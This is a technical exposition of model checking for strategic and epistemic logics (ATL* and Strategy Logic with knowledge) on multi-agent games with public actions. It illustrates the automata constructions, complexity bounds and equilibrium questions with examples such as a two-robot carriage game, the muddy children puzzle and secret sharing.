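Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan give an earlier version of the lemma in *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* (2018, first published in 2000). They study systems in which players communicate only by broadcast, and note that if a player cannot distinguish two histories, both contain the same publicly visible actions.

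In the carriage game with public actions, suppose the carriage starts at position 0. Robot 1 initially cannot tell whether it is at 0 or 2. If both robots push or both wait, robot 1 learns nothing. If exactly one pushes, the carriage would reach position 1 from only one of these two positions, so the colour of the floor reveals where it started. From then on, robot 1 always knows where the carriage is.

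Public actions also change what robot 1 can achieve. The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬pos1, which was false at position 0, is now true there under the objective semantics. Robot 1 acts as if it knew the carriage started at 0 and works out the current position from the moves it sees. It then waits at 0 and pushes at 2. This strategy is uniform because any two different histories that start at 0 contain different joint actions, so robot 1 can tell them apart.

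The same argument applies to every player and every coalition in a game with public actions, so under the objective semantics, hidden information does not affect the truth of an ATL* formula without knowledge operators. Hidden information does matter for knowledge operators and under the subjective semantics. The formula is still false under the subjective semantics because robot 1 cannot rule out a start at 2, and no first move is safe from both positions.

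### The muddy children puzzle

In the muddy children puzzle, some children have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees the other foreheads but not its own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, and then the children repeatedly say whether they know if they are muddy. After enough rounds, every child knows whether it is muddy.

Belardinelli and colleagues use the puzzle as an example of a game with public actions. A state records which children are muddy and what everyone said last. In each round the father says either that at least one child is muddy or that none is, and each child says either that it knows or that it does not know. With three children there are 8 initial states, 16 joint actions and 8 × 17 = 136 states. Below, 110 means that children 1 and 2 are muddy and child 3 is clean.

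According to the paper, the father has a strategy by which every child eventually knows whether it is muddy, even if nobody has to tell the truth. He uses a code in which he says "at least one child is muddy" in round i if and only if child i is muddy.

Under the paper's own definitions, however, the children never learn anything about their own foreheads. Child 1 cannot initially distinguish 110 from 010, and speaking changes nothing in the state except the record of what was said. So for every history that starts at 110, there is a history that starts at 010 in which everyone says the same things, and child 1 cannot tell the two apart. The father may be lying or breaking his code in one of them, but the knowledge operator K ranges over all histories, including that one.

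The code fails because K has the uninformed semantics, as *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies* (Belardinelli, Knight and colleagues, 2021) notes of the 2017 logic. With the informed semantics the code would work, because child 1 could discard histories in which the father departs from the code. Players of the cooperative card game Hanabi rely on this kind of inference. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) shows that a player who knows a teammate's strategy can learn something new from the teammate's action, and that the teammate may need to know this before the action is safe. Earlier work on broadcast systems, such as *Synthesis of Distributed Systems from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (van der Meyden and Wilke, 2005), also considers only runs in which the players follow their agreed protocol, so announcements can be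 informative.

One can also keep the uninformed semantics and change the game so that everyone notices a false statement. The state then also contains a round counter and a flag that all players see, and the flag goes up if anyone says something false. The father's statement is easy to check. The rule for the children is that a child who sees m muddy foreheads should say "I don't know" up to round m + 1 and "I know" from round m + 2 onwards. The counter can stop at three, so this game has at most 776 states, and still only 8 initial ones.

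Suppose the actual state is 110 and everyone follows these rules:

| | Starting states from which every statement would be true | Child 1 cannot rule out | Child 2 cannot rule out | Child 3 cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | all eight | 110, 010 | 110, 100 | 110, 111 |
| After round 1: father says "at least one", children say "I don't know" | all except 000 | 110, 010 | 110, 100 | 110, 111 |
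| After round 2: all children say "I don't know" | 110, 101, 011, 111 | 110 | 110 | 110, 111 |
| After round 3: children 1 and 2 say "I know", child 3 says "I don't know" | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

In round 1, the father's statement would have raised the flag if the play had started at 000. No child's list gets shorter, since each child can see mud and had already ruled out 000. But child 1 can now reason that if it were clean, child 2 would see no mud and would know from the father's statement that child 2 was muddy.

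In round 2, child 2 says that it does not know. At 010 this would be false and the flag would go up. The flag stays down, so child 1 rules out 010 and knows that it is muddy. Child 2 rules out 100 in the same way.

In round 3, children 1 and 2 say that they know. At 111, where all three children are muddy, each of them would see two muddy foreheads and would not know yet, so their statements would raise the flag. Child 3 therefore learns that it is clean.

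If all three children are muddy, they all say "I don't know" again in round 3. This happens only at 111, so afterwards all three know. If only one child is muddy, that child knows after round 1 and the other two know after round 2. The rule for the children thus matches what they know.

The lemma holds in both versions of the game. At every point, each of the eight starting states has a history with the same statements. In the published version, child 1 can't distinguish 010 from 110, so its list keeps two entries forever. The flag adds an observation that shortens the list.

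### Battleships and shifting alliances

In the muddy children puzzle, what the children see stays the same and only what they hear changes. Belardinelli and colleagues also sketch a game in which both change, a version of Battleships for three players. Each player secretly places 15 ships, covering 44 squares, on a 10 × 10 board. In the first phase of each round, every player announces whose board to attack and at which square. In the second phase, the players truthfully say whether they have been hit, and the boards change accordingly. A player whose ships have all been destroyed is out, and the last player left wins.

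All attacks and replies are public, so a player can be unsure only about where the other two placed their ships. Each reply may rule out some placements. The numbers of placements and joint actions are finite but enormous. If each player can attack any square on either opponent's board, a single round has 200³, or eight million, possible joint attacks.

The paper suggests making the replies truthful by limiting which actions are available in the second phase, but its definition of a game structure lets players choose any of their actions in every state. A visible flag for false replies, as in the muddy children game, would serve the same purpose.

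The paper gives the following formula as an example of what one might check:

⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F (lose₂ ∨ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F win₁).

Players 1 and 2 can together reach a point from which players 1 and 3 can together reach another point, at which player 2 has lost or player 1 can win alone. Player 1 allies with player 2, then turns against it with player 3's help. A formula for this property needs nested strategic operators with overlapping coalitions. Synthesis problems, where the task is to find a single joint strategy for one fixed team, cannot express it.

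Under the objective semantics, the formula is true exactly if it would be true with all three boards face up. Player 1's strategy may happen to aim at the squares where the ships are, even though player 1 cannot know where they are. Finding out what the players could knowingly achieve requires the subjective semantics.

### Shuffled cards and private coin tosses

A game can have public actions even if players observe some things privately. For example, a card game in which players draw from a shuffled pack can meet this condition if the initial state fixes the order of the whole pack. Everyone sees a player draw, but only that player sees the card. The draw gives that player private information about the initial state, but it adds no new uncertainty because the card was already determined.

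Bridge fits in the same way. The cards can be dealt in about 5 × 10²⁸ ways, and each deal is a possible initial state. For a player who has seen only their own 13 cards, about 8 × 10¹⁶ deals remain possible. Once the dummy's hand is face up on the table, the player who plays both hands sees 26 cards, and at most 10,400,600 deals remain possible.

The condition of public actions allows any set of initial states, so the players' starting information may be correlated. In Bridge, for example, a player who holds a card knows that nobody else has it. Lomuscio and colleagues prove a stronger result about the structure of players' knowledge for games in which each player starts out ignorant of what the others hold, which include Battleships and Stratego but not Bridge.

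The initial state can also include cryptographic secrets. In *Verification of Broadcasting Multi-Agent Systems against an Epistemic Strategy Logic*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2017) model a game in which each player starts with a share of a secret that a certain number of shares together determine. The players then broadcast messages, which may be true or false, and each wants to learn the secret.

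A game with public actions cannot model an unending series of private coin tosses. Suppose player 1 sees the result of a new toss in every round and player 2 never does. After b rounds there are 2^b possible sequences of results, and player 2 cannot tell them apart. But in a game with public actions and N initial states, at most N histories can look the same to player 2. One could encode ten tosses in 1,024 initial states, but no finite number is enough for an unending series.

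The tosses cannot happen during play either. If a player called "nature" tosses the coin, the toss is a public action, so everyone sees the result. If the transition function picks the next state at random, the starting state and the joint actions no longer determine the history. *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies* points out that only this part of the lemma needs deterministic transitions. With random transitions, histories that a player cannot distinguish would still share the same joint actions, but the number of such histories for each initial state could keep growing.

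The undecidable games rely on continuing private communication. *Verification of Broadcasting Multi-Agent Systems against an Epistemic Strategy Logic* traces the undecidability of ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G p to a combination of two features: players 1 and 2 each see something the other misses, and player 3 can communicate with each of them privately. Public actions remove only the second feature. In *Decidable Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Bounded Private Actions*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) prove that model checking remains decidable even with some private actions, provided that all actions are public after some fixed number of rounds.

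## Checking ATL* with knowledge when all actions are public

When all actions are public, an initial state and a sequence of joint actions identify each history, and players can confuse two histories only if both contain the same sequence of joint actions. Belardinelli and colleagues use these facts in a model-checking algorithm for ATL* with knowledge operators. For every subformula φ and every initial state s, the algorithm constructs a deterministic finite automaton M(φ, s) that accepts a sequence u of joint actions exactly when φ is true after the history that starts at s and follows u. It starts with the smallest subformulas and works outwards. The whole formula is true in the game if its automata for all initial states accept the empty sequence, which represents a play before anyone has acted.

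In the carriage game with public actions, each state stores the last joint action, which both robots can see. To keep the automata small, we assume the carriage starts at position 0 or 2. Robot 2 can tell these positions apart by the texture of the floor, but Robot 1 sees only the floor's colour, which is the same at both.

### Atoms, Boolean combinations and individual knowledge

The automaton for an atom p simulates the game. It starts in the initial state s, moves from state t to δ(t, J) when it reads J, and accepts if p is true in the state it has reached. To negate a formula, the algorithm swaps accepting and rejecting states. For φ₁ ∧ φ₂, it runs the automata for φ₁ and φ₂ in parallel and accepts if both accept.

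Because player a can be unsure only about the initial state, the automaton for K_a φ runs M(φ, t) for every initial state t in parallel on the same input. It also stores the current game state reached from each initial state, and a list of the initial states that a cannot rule out. It permanently removes t from the list as soon as the game state reached from t looks different to a from the one reached from the actual initial state s. The automaton accepts if M(φ, t) accepts for every t on the list.

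For the formula K_1 pos0 and a carriage that actually starts at 0, the automaton has four states. These states do not include the last joint action, which is the same for both starts.

| State | Carriage if it started at 0 | Carriage if it started at 2 | Starts robot 1 cannot rule out | Both push or both wait | Only robot 1 pushes | Only robot 2 pushes | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
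| A (at the beginning) | 0 | 2 | 0, 2 | A | C | D | no |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | B | C | D | yes |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | C | D | B | no |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0 | D | B | C | no |

The automaton rejects in state A because the carriage would be at 2 if it had started there. If robot 1 now pushes alone and then robot 2 pushes alone, the automaton goes from A to C and then to B. The carriage is back at 0, and robot 1 now knows this because the colour of the floor after the first push revealed where it had started. States A and B contain the same positions and differ only in the list, which is how the automaton represents perfect recall.

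The automaton for a carriage that starts at 2 has the same transitions. After the first solo push its list contains only 2, and it accepts in C instead of B, because a carriage that started at 2 is at position 0 in C.

### Distributed and common knowledge

For D_A φ, an initial state stays on the list as long as no member of A can rule it out. Together, the two robots can distinguish the initial states from the outset, so the automaton for D_{1,2} pos0 accepts whenever the carriage is at 0.

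For common knowledge, Belardinelli and colleagues reuse the automaton for K_a φ, but keep an initial state on the list as long as, at every step, a chain links the state reached from it to the actual state. Each link in the chain is a pair of states that some member of the group confuses. This matches their definition of common knowledge, which is stricter than the usual one. In state B, robot 1 knows where the carriage started, robot 2 has always known, and each knows that the other knows, at every level. Yet C_{1,2} pos0 is false there by their definition. The two possible histories visit positions 0, 1, 0 and 2, 0, 2. Robot 1 confuses positions 0 and 2, and robot 2 confuses positions 0 and 1, so at each step one of the robots confuses the two positions, although neither confuses the two complete histories.

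In some games the automaton also does not match the definition. Two states reached by different joint actions can be linked through a third state, which player 1 cannot distinguish from the first and player 2 cannot distinguish from the second. The definition then relates histories with different joint actions, which the automaton never compares. This cannot happen if every state stores the last joint action and players confuse only states that store the same joint action.

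Both problems disappear if one defines common knowledge by chains of whole histories, each of which some member cannot distinguish from the next. All histories in such a chain have the same joint actions. The automaton must then store, for each member, which pairs of initial states that member still cannot distinguish, and model checking remains decidable with the same overall complexity.

### Strategic ability

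To evaluate ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, the algorithm first replaces the largest parts of ψ that are true or false after a history by new atoms. Consider the formula

⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F K_1 pos0,

which means that the robots can bring about a situation in which robot 1 knows that the carriage is at 0. If k stands for K_1 pos0, then ψ becomes F k, which contains only a temporal operator. The truth of k depends on more than the current position, as states A and B show. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore allow atoms whose truth depends on the history, provided that a finite automaton can determine it, and the algorithm has already built that automaton.

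Next, the algorithm converts ψ into a deterministic parity automaton and runs it in parallel with the automata for the atoms. The combined automaton E reads an infinite sequence of joint actions and accepts if ψ is true of the resulting play. For F k, the parity automaton needs only two states: one with the number 1 for "k has not been true yet" and one with the number 0 for "k has been true". Combined with the four states in the table, these give E at most eight states.

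The algorithm must then determine whether the coalition has suitable strategies, which it represents as a tree with a node for each finite sequence u of joint actions. For each member of A and each initial state t, the label of node u gives the action that the member chooses after starting at t and following u. Histories that a player cannot distinguish contain the same joint actions, so they belong to the same node. Uniformity is therefore a condition on single nodes. If player a cannot distinguish t from t′ after u, the label must give a the same action for both. A tree automaton can check this by keeping one bit for each player and pair of initial states, and switching the bit off when the player can tell the pair apart. With private actions, uniformity could require the same action at nodes on distant branches, which a tree automaton cannot compare.

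Besides checking uniformity, the tree automaton runs E along every branch on which the members of A follow the strategies in the tree. It accepts the tree if E accepts all these branches. E has to be deterministic because branches share their beginnings, and a nondeterministic automaton might need to guess differently on the shared part depending on how the branch continues.

For each state q of E, the algorithm tests whether this tree automaton accepts at least one tree when E starts in q. If it does, q becomes an accepting state of M(⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, s). The automaton M(⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, s) then runs E on the history so far and accepts if E ends in one of these accepting states.

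In the example, a suitable tree assigns "push" to robot 1 and "wait" to robot 2 in the first round, wherever the carriage started. If the carriage started at 2, it is now at 0, and robot 1 knows this. If it started at 0, the tree assigns "push" to robot 2 and "wait" to robot 1 in the next round, which leads to state B. The formula is true from both starts.

### What the algorithm costs

Let g be the number of game states, n the number of states in the largest automaton that the algorithm has already built for a part of the formula, ℓ the length of ψ after the replacement and k the number of atoms in it. The automata have at most the following sizes, up to constant factors:

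| Formula | Number of automaton states |
|---|---|
| Atom | g |
| ¬φ | n |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | n² |
| K_a φ, D_A φ or C_A φ | (2 · g · n)^g |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ | 2^(2^O(ℓ)) · n^k · 2^O(g²) |

The bound for knowledge arises because the automaton stores a bit for the list, a game state and a state of the automaton for φ for each of the at most g initial states. In the carriage example, each of the two initial states has two possible bit values, three positions and three states of the automaton for the atom. This gives (2 · 3 · 3)² = 324 combinations, of which the automaton can reach only four.

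For a strategic operator, the double exponential comes from the parity automaton for ψ, and the factor 2^O(g²) from the bits that check uniformity. The algorithm must also test the tree automata, which takes N^O(m) steps for an automaton with N states and m different parity numbers, and m can be exponential in ℓ.

The automata stay at most doubly exponential in size, however deeply the operators are nested. Let z be g plus the length of the whole formula. A single step turns automata with n states into automata with at most 2^(2^O(z)) · n^(2^O(z)) states, so the logarithm of the size grows by a factor of 2^O(z) plus a term of the same order. After at most z steps the logarithm is at most 2^O(z²), so the automata have at most 2^(2^O(z²)) states. Without public actions, model checking with nested knowledge operators is much harder. Belardinelli and colleagues cite a result of van der Meyden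 and Shilov that it is non-elementary even for a logic that combines individual knowledge with temporal operators and has no strategies.

No algorithm can do better than double exponential time in general. Model checking ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ψ is 2EXPTIME-hard even for two players with perfect information when ψ contains only temporal operators. Storing the last joint action in the state turns such a game into one with public actions. This preserves truth values and increases the number of states only polynomially. Model checking ATL* with individual, common and distributed knowledge is therefore 2EXPTIME-complete on games with public actions, as it is for ATL* with perfect information.

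Hidden information can still increase the running time, even though the problem stays in the same complexity class as with perfect information. With perfect information and formulas of bounded length, the time is polynomial in the size of the game. *Concurrent Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Maubert, Pinchinat and colleagues, 2020) gives the algorithm for public actions a running time that is doubly exponential in the formula and exponential in the game. For large games and short formulas, this difference matters more than the doubly exponential dependence on the formula, which both cases share.

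Maubert and colleagues also use this bound to extend the result to games described by a starting situation and a list of actions with preconditions and effects. The full game can be exponentially larger than this description. Because the algorithm is only exponential in the size of the full game, it is doubly exponential in the size of the description, and the problem is again 2EXPTIME-complete. Some joint actions have several possible outcomes, for instance when two robots push the same container in opposite directions. A scheduler then decides which push takes effect. Maubert and colleagues turn the scheduler into an extra player whose choices everybody sees, which makes the transitions deterministic again.

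The complexity analysis of Belardinelli and colleagues assumes a fixed number of players. This is a mild assumption if a game lists all its states, because different joint actions from one state must lead to different states, so g already grows with the number of players. The assumption matters more when one starts from a compact description of a game and adds players. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby show in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* that even for plain ATL with perfect information, model checking becomes harder when the number of players is not fixed.

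### Strategies that players know to work

Under the subjective semantics, the automaton for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ runs a copy of E for each initial state that some member of the coalition cannot rule out. It accepts only if the same tree works for all these states.

For example, the automaton for ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬pos1 rejects in state A of the table. Some tree works for each start, but no single tree works for both, because robot 1 has no first move that is safe in both cases. In B, C and D only one start remains on the list, so the two semantics give the same result.

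To test for a common tree after some rounds of play, the algorithm must track where each remaining start has led and which starts each member still cannot tell apart. Belardinelli and colleagues describe this step only briefly and do not mention that information, but the automaton can store it. They state that the complexity result also holds for the subjective semantics.

The automata read the entire history, so players keep their memories when the algorithm evaluates a strategic operator inside another one. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, point out that the standard semantics of ATL* works differently. There, players forget their earlier observations at each nested operator and begin collecting them afresh. They show that this makes no difference for objective ability but changes which formulas are true for subjective ability. An example is

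⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬pos1.

If robot 1 pushes alone and then robot 2 pushes alone, robot 1 knows where the carriage started. Once the carriage is at position 0 or 2, robot 1 can knowingly keep it away from position 1. The formula is true if robot 1 remembers what it learned, but false if robot 1 forgets it when the inner operator is evaluated, because robot 1 is then once again unable to tell position 0 from position 2.

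### Finite memory is enough

If a tree automaton accepts any tree, it accepts one that a finite machine can generate. This is a standard consequence of a theorem by Michael Rabin, and the emptiness test can produce such a machine. Belardinelli and colleagues conclude that whenever ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in a game with public actions, the coalition has a winning joint strategy that needs only finite memory.

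When the carriage starts at position 0, robot 1 needs only a two-state machine to keep it away from position 1. In one state the robot waits, and it switches to the other state if robot 2 pushes. In the other state it pushes, and it switches back if robot 2 waits.

This guarantee does not hold for games with private actions. In the games that Dima and Ţiplea construct, whenever ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok is false, a search can discover this. If the formula also had a finite-memory winning strategy whenever it was true, a parallel search through such strategies would discover that, and the problem would be decidable. But the problem is undecidable, so some of these games can be won only with unlimited memory.

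Belardinelli and colleagues suggest that their result could help to model players with bounded memory, such as people who play Bridge. Its use for this is limited because the machines that the algorithm produces can be doubly exponential in size. Even when a finite-memory strategy exists, it may need more memory than a given player has.

The same method can produce strategies for a group of players from a specification that mixes temporal and knowledge operators freely, such as "a will eventually know that p will always be true". One replaces each K_a ψ with K_a ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ, where ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ means that ψ is true on every possible continuation, and checks whether all players together can guarantee the resulting formula. Belardinelli and colleagues present this as a way to solve the synthesis problem that van der Meyden and Wilke studied for broadcast systems. But the method uses the uninformed semantics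 of knowledge, while van der Meyden and Wilke use the informed one, so it solves a different version of the problem.

### Cheaper fragments and available tools

Formulas without knowledge operators are easier to check under the objective semantics. Hidden information does not affect their truth in games with public actions, so one can delete the indistinguishability relations and use the algorithms for perfect information. Model checking is then PTIME-complete for plain ATL. For ATL* without knowledge, it remains 2EXPTIME-complete because the hardness proof uses no knowledge operators, but it takes time polynomial in the size of the game when the formula's length is bounded.

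Model checking is also easier for ATL with knowledge than for full ATL* with knowledge. One can build a game with perfect information whose positions record the actual start, the state that each possible start has led to, and which starts each player still cannot tell apart. The carriage with two starts gives eight positions, one for each combination of an actual start and one of the four situations in the table. Whether a knowledge formula holds then depends only on the current position. Each strategic operator in ATL governs a single temporal operator, so the backwards algorithm for perfect information can evaluate it. The new game is at most exponentially larger than the original, so model checking ATL with knowledge under the objective semantics is in EXPTIME. This argument does not work for the subjective semantics, where one strategy has to succeed from several starts. Belardinelli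 and colleagues left optimal algorithms for such fragments to future work.

They also planned to implement their algorithms in an extension of MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. As *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022) notes, MCMAS handles hidden information by restricting players to memoryless strategies. No known tool implements the automata for public actions, and Belardinelli and colleagues report no implementation in their 2018 paper on bounded private actions either.

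The existing tools for hidden information with perfect recall are designed for arbitrary games, for which no complete algorithm exists. Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems*, approximate such a game by one with perfect information in which a formula can be true, false or undefined. A true or false answer also holds for the original game. If the answer is undefined, their program refines the approximation and tries again, but it may never reach an answer. Ferrando and Malvone, in *Strategy RV*, approximate the answer with runtime verification, which monitors a system while it runs, and test their tool on a scenario with the Curiosity rover.

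For plain ATL under the objective semantics, any model checker for ATL with perfect information already gives the correct answer on a game with public actions, so none of this is necessary.

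## Strategy Logic when all actions are public

ATL* cannot express Nash equilibria, even with knowledge operators. *Verification of Broadcasting Multi-Agent Systems against an Epistemic Strategy Logic* therefore adds knowledge operators to Strategy Logic. Every ATL* formula with knowledge can be translated into the combined logic, ESL, so model checking ESL is undecidable in general. The paper proves that the problem is decidable on games with public actions, although no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time.

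### Formulas about strategies and knowledge

ESL has a single kind of formula:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ | ⟨⟨x⟩⟩φ | (a, x)φ | K_a φ | C_A φ | D_A φ

A formula is true or false for a history h and an assignment χ, which gives a strategy to every player and every variable. Bindings and temporal operators work as in Strategy Logic. K_a φ is true if φ is true, with the same χ, after every history that player a cannot distinguish from h.

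The histories that a considers possible may contain moves that contradict χ, but because χ stays the same, each of them continues according to χ. Players can therefore predict one another's moves as if they knew everyone's strategy, but they cannot use that knowledge to interpret moves already made.

### When two players share a strategy

A formula can assign the same strategy to several players. The formula ⟨⟨x⟩⟩φ requires a strategy that is uniform for every player to whom φ assigns x and that chooses only actions available to all of them.

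Take the carriage game with public actions, and suppose the carriage starts at 0 or 2. Robot 2 can tell these positions apart and robot 1 cannot. Let push₂ be true if robot 2 pushed in the last round. The formula

⟨⟨x⟩⟩⟨⟨y⟩⟩(1, y)(2, x) K₁(pos2 ↔ X push₂)

means that for some pair of strategies, robot 1 knows that robot 2 is about to push if the carriage is at 2 and to wait if it is at 0. This is true, because robot 2 can make its first move depend on the texture of the floor. If both robots have to use x, the formula becomes

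⟨⟨x⟩⟩(1, x)(2, x) K₁(pos2 ↔ X push₂),

which is false. The strategy x must now be uniform for robot 1 as well, so it prescribes the same first move at both positions.

If the carriage can also start at 1, a shared strategy has to prescribe the same first move at all three positions, because robot 1 cannot tell 0 from 2 and robot 2 cannot tell 0 from 1. Both robots can tell 1 from 2, but a shared strategy cannot use this difference, because it has to prescribe the same move at 1 as at 0, and the same move at 2 as at 0. In general, a shared strategy can depend only on what is common knowledge among the players who share it, if common knowledge is defined by chains of whole histories.

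The requirement applies to every binding in the scope of the quantifier. In ⟨⟨x⟩⟩((2, x)φ₁ ∧ (1, x)φ₂), x must be uniform for both robots, even though only one robot uses it in each half. Berthon and colleagues instead state in the quantifier what the strategy may depend on.

Both example formulas contain K₁. Without knowledge operators, uniformity makes no difference, as with ATL*. Even a shared strategy can then do whatever perfect information would allow from the actual start, by responding to each sequence of joint actions in the same way from every other start. The algorithms for Strategy Logic with perfect information therefore work for formulas without knowledge operators. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (2020) makes a similar remark about games with a single initial situation, where an algorithm does not need to check uniformity.

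### Turning strategies into labels on a tree

For full ESL, the decision procedure translates the question into monadic second-order logic (MSO), which quantifies over the nodes of an infinite tree and over sets of nodes. By Rabin's theorem, an algorithm can decide whether an MSO formula is true of such a tree, provided finite automata can compute the tree's labels.

The tree comes from the algorithm for ATL*, in which a strategy labels each sequence of joint actions with one action for each possible start. If the carriage can start at 0 or 2, the label (wait, push) at the root means "wait if it started at 0, push if it started at 2". A strategy for robot 2 may have this label at the root, but a strategy for robot 1 may not. At the node where robot 1 alone has pushed, robot 1 has learned the start, so a strategy for either robot may have the label. Uniformity only restricts the label at each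 node, so MSO can express it. When players share a strategy, the translation adds the restrictions for all of them.

A mark on one node, together with a start, represents the current history. The operator X moves the mark to the next node that the players' strategies lead to. K_a leaves the mark where it is and ranges over every start that player a cannot rule out. A strategy quantifier becomes a quantifier over labellings. The size of the resulting MSO formula is polynomial in the size of the game and the original formula.

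### Why each alternation is expensive

An algorithm for MSO builds tree automata for a formula from the inside out. Consider ⟨⟨x⟩⟩⟦z⟧⟨⟨y⟩⟩θ, where ⟦z⟧ means "for all strategies z" and θ contains no strategy quantifiers. The automaton for θ reads trees labelled with all three strategies. To handle ⟨⟨y⟩⟩, the algorithm replaces this automaton with a nondeterministic one that reads only the labels for x and z and guesses those for y as it moves down the tree.

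The quantifier ⟦z⟧ means that no z is a counterexample. The algorithm must therefore complement the automaton, let it guess z, and complement it again before it can guess x. Complementing a nondeterministic tree automaton can make it exponentially larger, so the two alternations add two exponentials. Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind need no complementation between them, because the automaton can guess their strategies together. Mogavero and colleagues use alternating automata, which are easy to complement but grow exponentially in the guessing step.

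Bounded uncertainty keeps the set of labels finite but does not prevent this growth. With N starts and m actions, a node has at most m^N possible labels for a strategy. But even when players see everything, y may depend on the whole of z, including what z prescribes after histories that never occur.

Mogavero and colleagues identify a fragment, called one-goal, in which y can be chosen without all this information. In this fragment, each temporal goal comes with its own quantifiers and bindings for all players. Choosing an action for y after some history then requires knowing only what the earlier strategies prescribe after that same history. An algorithm can quantify over actions at each node instead of over complete strategies, which avoids the repeated exponentials. An equilibrium formula lies outside this fragment because it compares several plays that share some of the same strategies.

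### Upper and lower bounds

*Verification of Broadcasting Multi-Agent Systems against an Epistemic Strategy Logic* states the complexity as "decidable and non-elementary complete". The upper bound comes from Rabin's algorithm. The lower bound comes from Mogavero and colleagues, who show that with perfect information, model checking Strategy Logic is k-EXPSPACE-hard for formulas with k quantifier alternations, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory bounded by a tower of k exponentials. This lower bound carries over to public actions because the state can store the last joint action.

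*Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts* (Laroussinie and Markey, 2014) gives a more exact complexity bound for a related logic, in which strategic operators do not discard earlier strategies. Model checking for this logic is k-EXPTIME-complete for formulas with k nested strategy quantifiers.

Some parts of ESL have elementary complexity on games with public actions. ATL* with knowledge is in 2EXPTIME. The one-goal fragment without knowledge operators is 2EXPTIME-complete, because the same result for perfect information carries over. In general, the height of the tower of exponentials depends on how deeply the formula nests its operators, not on the game. Additional starts make the MSO formula longer but do not nest its quantifiers more deeply.

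The later journal version, *Verification of multi-agent systems with public actions against strategy logic* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2020), proves decidability for Strategy Logic with equality, which can also state that two strategies are the same. This logic can define evolutionarily stable strategies, for example. A strategy x is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy y, either x does better against x than y does, or they do equally well against x and x does better against y than y does. The formula needs equality to state that y differs from x. This textbook condition is very hard to meet in games that never end, because y may differ from x only after histories that never occur, and then y does exactly as well as x.

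### Equilibria and rational synthesis

Suppose each player a has a goal γ_a, which may contain temporal and knowledge operators. Let eq stand for the condition that the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which is the conjunction, over all these players, of

⟨⟨y⟩⟩(a, y)γ_a → γ_a.

Rational synthesis asks whether a system can satisfy a requirement φ when its components pursue goals of their own. It has several versions:

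| Question | Formula | Alternations |
|---|---|---|
| Does some Nash equilibrium satisfy φ? | ⟨⟨x₁⟩⟩…⟨⟨xₙ⟩⟩(1, x₁)…(n, xₙ)(φ ∧ eq) | 1 |
| Do all Nash equilibria satisfy φ? | ⟦x₁⟧…⟦xₙ⟧(1, x₁)…(n, xₙ)(eq → φ) | 1 |
| Does the system, player 0, have a strategy that ensures φ whenever players 1 to n are in equilibrium? | ⟨⟨x₀⟩⟩⟦x₁⟧…⟦xₙ⟧(0, x₀)(1, x₁)…(n, xₙ)(eq → φ) | 2 |

If φ is always true, the first formula holds exactly when an equilibrium exists. On games with public actions, all three questions are decidable. If the answer to the first is yes, the algorithm can compute equilibrium strategies that need only finite memory. ESL can also express stronger kinds of equilibrium, such as k-resilient ones, in which no group of up to k players can gain by deviating together.

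These formulas require an equilibrium from each start separately, so the players may not know that their strategies form one. Suppose the carriage starts at 0 or 2, robot 1's goal is to keep it away from position 1 forever, and robot 2's goal is to make it reach position 1. From 0, robot 1 can succeed against any strategy of robot 2 by acting as if it knew the carriage started at 0. Such a strategy, together with any strategy for robot 2, is an equilibrium from 0. A different strategy works from 2, so the equilibrium formula is true at both starts.

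One can ask for more by putting a knowledge operator after the bindings:

⟨⟨x₁⟩⟩⟨⟨x₂⟩⟩(1, x₁)(2, x₂) K₁ eq.

Now the same strategies must form an equilibrium from both starts. This formula is false, because robot 1 has no first move that is safe from both starts. A designer who wants the same equilibrium to work from every possible start can add a passive player who sees only the joint actions, and require that this player knows eq.

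### Sharing a secret

The 2017 paper illustrates ESL with a secret-sharing game, in which any m of the n shares determine the secret and each player decides what to reveal. In Shamir's scheme, the shares are values of an unknown polynomial of degree m − 1, and the secret is the polynomial's value at 0.

In an example with two players, the shares are f(1) and f(2), where f(x) = c₀ + c₁x, arithmetic is modulo 3, and the secret c₀ is 1 or 2. There are six such polynomials and hence six starts. When player 1's share is 0, the secret is 1 if player 2's share is 2, and it is 2 if player 2's share is 1. Each share alone is compatible with both secrets, but the two shares together determine the secret.

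In each round, every player broadcasts a message from a fixed finite set. Player i also has a private variable sᵢ for what it thinks the secret s is, and its goal is

F G K_i(sᵢ = s),

meaning that from some point on, it knows that its value is correct. The formula to check is the first one in the table, where φ might require, for example, that the players only make true statements. The paper describes the model and the formula but does not prove by hand that a particular instance has an equilibrium, and it reports no run of an algorithm. Its theorem guarantees that an algorithm could decide the question for deterministic strategies.

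If messages are the only new information, the formula does not capture the intended problem, because a player can never rule out that an announcement is false, as with the father's code in the muddy children puzzle. No player can then reach its goal, so every choice of strategies is trivially an equilibrium.

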